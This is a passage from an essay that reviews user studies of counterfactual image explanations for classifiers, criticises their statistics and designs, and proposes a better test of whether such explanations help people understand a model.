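The overall difference of 3.7 percentage points was not significant (P = 0.441), though a study of this size could miss a small advantage. Participants did far worse with the concepts, scoring 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal.

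Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias and the importance of the legs, but misled some of them about the background. Sixt and colleagues had pre-registered only the two overall comparisons with the grid, publishing those hypotheses and tests before collecting any data. They corrected the tests for single attributes, which were not pre-registered, for the number they ran. The differences for legs, colour and background remained significant (P = 0.033 for both colour and background), but a new study should still confirm these findings.

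The participants' written answers explain the mistakes about the background. With counterfactuals, 29 people wrote that they saw no change in the background and so considered it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, of whom 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 that the change was too faint to matter. A second network, trained to measure the attributes, showed that the background did change, by an average of 0.045 along each row on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the legs.

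This happened under conditions that favoured counterfactuals, because the classifier was built on the invertible network itself and no separately trained generator could add its own biases. A GAN or a diffusion model could change irrelevant features much more visibly.

How much a feature changed was also a poor guide to how much the classifier relied on it. The shape of the blocks changed by 0.62 and their colour by 0.44, although the classifier relied more on colour.

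The uneven exclusion of participants is another reason for caution. In each group, 80 people completed the study. Sixt and colleagues then excluded those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, removing 18 people from the counterfactual group but only 9 from the grid group. If these people would also have scored badly, excluding them made counterfactuals look better than they were. The difference may also mean that counterfactuals are harder to understand than a sorted grid.

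*GANterfactual* (2022), by Mertes and colleagues, is more favourable to counterfactuals. People without medical training saw explanations of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Those who saw counterfactuals formed significantly better mental models of the classifier than those who saw heat maps from LIME or LRP, two standard methods. According to Sixt and colleagues, participants had to predict the classifier's output, which does measure understanding. But an advantage over heat maps doesn't show that counterfactuals would beat a sorted grid. Heat maps may be easy to beat, since highlighted regions did much worse than plain pictures in Sixt and colleagues' study.

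### Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) extended progressive exaggeration to chest X-rays and tested it on 12 radiology residents. Each resident examined six X-rays for an enlarged heart, made a diagnosis and then saw the classifier's decision. The decision was shown first without an explanation, then with each of three explanations in random order: a heat map, a video from a CycleGAN (a GAN that translates between healthy and diseased images without using the classifier) and a counterfactual video. After each of the four presentations, the residents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the system had reached its assessment.

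The average rating was 3.72 with the counterfactual video, 3.31 with the heat map, 3.24 with the CycleGAN and 3.14 with no explanation. Only the difference between the counterfactual and no explanation was significant (p = 0.018), so the study doesn't show that counterfactuals were rated higher than heat maps. The analysis also treated the 288 ratings as independent, although they came from 12 people. The paper reports that residents chose the counterfactual as the most helpful explanation in 57% of cases, which conflicts with the average of 0.24 in its table for the same question.

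The residents also rated the CycleGAN's images as slightly more realistic and more like the original patient. However, they agreed less that the changes in the CycleGAN video were related to an enlarged heart (2.83, against 3.46 for the counterfactual), and many saw no change in the CycleGAN video.

These ratings measure whether people think they know what the classifier uses. Singla and colleagues didn't test whether the residents were right, and some comments suggest they might not have been. In 23 responses to the version without an explanation, residents said they understood the decision because it was correct, or assumed the system had measured the heart as they would have.

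*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study in which van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations for a simulated app that advises diabetics on insulin. Counterfactuals made people no better at predicting the correct outcome than no explanation did, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. The study used numerical and categorical data rather than images, but there is an obvious risk that counterfactual images will also satisfy people without giving them insight.

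Radiologists' confidence is difficult to interpret for a similar reason. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, using counterfactuals and conventional heat maps. Higher confidence is useful only if it rises mainly for correct predictions, so ratings need to be reported separately for correct and incorrect ones. Written comments can be more informative. One radiologist, quoted in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), found animated counterfactuals more intuitive than heat maps and, for most conditions, became more confident that the classifier was using the right feature. But the radiologist also noticed cases in which the classifier correctly predicted a mass while apparently missing some large masses.

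### Getting better at a task

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their exchanged regions could teach people to identify birds. In each session, a participant learned to distinguish two species from nine training pictures and then classified five new ones from memory. The study had three versions, which differed only in the feedback after a wrong answer during training. Participants saw either the regions that distinguished the two birds, a Grad-CAM heat map, or only a message that the answer was wrong.

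The participants were 26 graduate students of machine learning, who did an average of 6.2 sessions each. They classified 78.8% of the test pictures correctly after counterfactual feedback, 74.3% after heat maps and 71.1% after feedback without an explanation. Researchers usually require a confidence level of 95% to call a difference significant, but the advantage of counterfactuals reached only 87% over no explanation and 51% over heat maps. In a smaller study, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without explanations.

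Both results are in the same direction, but they are weak evidence. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the main experiment would have needed more than 100 participants. A larger study could show whether the feedback improves people's performance, but not whether they understand the classifier, because the test measured only how well they recognised birds. If the classifier had relied on the water behind one species, feedback that marked the water might have made people worse at recognising the bird elsewhere.

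Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) have the same aim in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, and use a diffusion model to generate the images. Each image shows the smallest changes that turn a member of one category into a member of another, where even experts find the differences hard to put into words. As in Goyal and colleagues' work with birds, people use the images to learn about the categories rather than a classifier's faults.

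*PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for studying peer reviews written with the help of language models, reproduces a review that raises a reasonable objection to this study, though the review may itself be partly machine-written. The review points out that the comparison group saw unpaired pictures without enhanced contrast, so the counterfactuals' advantage might have come from stronger contrast, which viewers could have produced themselves with a slider.

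### What people draw when they explain a mistake

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the counterfactuals themselves. They told 42 computer science students the correct label and the classifier's label for each of 50 handwritten digits that the classifier had mislabelled. The students then edited the images to help the classifier label them correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. Five more students did the same task with 30 mislabelled doodles.

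The researchers compared the students' edited pictures with those of four algorithms, including the one from Wachter and colleagues' 2017 paper. Even when told to change as little as possible, the students changed the digits more than three of the algorithms did. The fourth, REVISE, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder, made changes about as large as the students' or larger. When a classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, the students drew in the rotor blades. The algorithms changed a few pixels in ways people could hardly see, or failed to produce a counterfactual.

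The students' pictures were also closer to typical members of the correct class. This may be partly because the analysis averaged all the students' edits of each picture before comparing them with the algorithms' edits. An average of 42 drawings of a 5 is likely to look more typical than most of the individual drawings. Averaging can't explain why the students' changes were larger, because it can't increase the average distance between the edits and the original.

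Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations that resemble typical members of the class. But their experiment shows what people draw, which isn't quite the same as what they prefer to see, and it didn't test whether anyone learned from the results. The students didn't know how the classifier worked, so they drew what they thought a 5 or a helicopter should look like. A developer looking for a shortcut needs to see what the classifier uses to identify a helicopter, even if that is only a patch of blue sky.

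Still, the study is one more reason to set the target some way past the decision boundary, since the smallest change may not be the easiest to understand.

### How few methods have user studies

Delaney and colleagues put the share of counterfactual methods with a specific user test at about 7%, out of more than 100 methods for all kinds of data. They give no percentage for images. They found only a handful of papers with user tests on images, judged that most of these had serious flaws, and considered three informative. (Their review also states that 31% of papers on counterfactuals included some kind of user evaluation, but the count it gives, 36 of 127, is 28%.)

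One of the three is Goyal and colleagues' bird experiment. In another, Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people make drawings for a classifier to identify. When it failed, showing people similar drawings from the correct class improved their ratings of how well they understood the classifier, but showing them similar drawings from other classes did not. The drawings shown were existing ones by other people, so this was only a loose test of counterfactuals. In the third, Akula and colleagues reported that their own method did best among ten conditions, but only 20 experts took part, two per condition, with five test pictures each.

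A search for user studies of diffusion-based counterfactuals from 2024 to 2026 found none that compared how well people understood a classifier with them and with a simple baseline such as a sorted grid. Chiquier and colleagues taught people categories instead, and *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025) tested realism. In that test, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, including three of the paper's co-authors, tried to pick out the generated retinal image from a set of three. This measures how realistic the images are, but not whether people learn what the classifier uses. The methods with the best flip rates and the most realistic pictures therefore have the least evidence that they help anyone understand a classifier.

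### Designing a test of usefulness

A researcher who claims that a method helps people understand a classifier could test it as follows:

1. Generate pictures in which a program controls every attribute, and make some attributes predict the class. Train the classifier, then change each attribute alone to measure which ones it really uses. A planted bias isn't enough, since the classifier may not have learned it.
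2. Randomly assign participants to see either the counterfactuals or the same number of unedited pictures sorted by the classifier's score.
3. Ask about each attribute separately, including at least one that the classifier ignores but the generator tends to change.
4. Publish the planned tests for every attribute in advance, along with the rules for excluding participants.

Including an irrelevant attribute helps test whether people merely report whatever they see changing. In Sixt and colleagues' study, three of the five attributes were relevant, so someone who marked all five as relevant would have scored 60%. Studies should therefore report results for relevant and irrelevant attributes separately. They could also show another group counterfactuals for a control classifier that doesn't use the planted feature, to check that people aren't just learning about the generator.

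Another possible addition is the alterfactual, a picture in which irrelevant features change as much as possible while the classifier's output stays the same. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) describes a study of whether alterfactuals are better at showing people what a classifier ignores. Participants saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither for a clothing classifier. For Peeky and Stretchy, a row of animals with the same score but very different backgrounds might have prevented some of the mistakes about the background.

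The questions should be about how the classifier behaves, because people's opinions of it can be misleading. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The study would also need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% correct on a single attribute, at the usual 5% significance level. Sixt and colleagues put the cost of comparing one method with their grid at about £1,400 with 80 people in each group, so a study with 200 in each would cost roughly £3,500.
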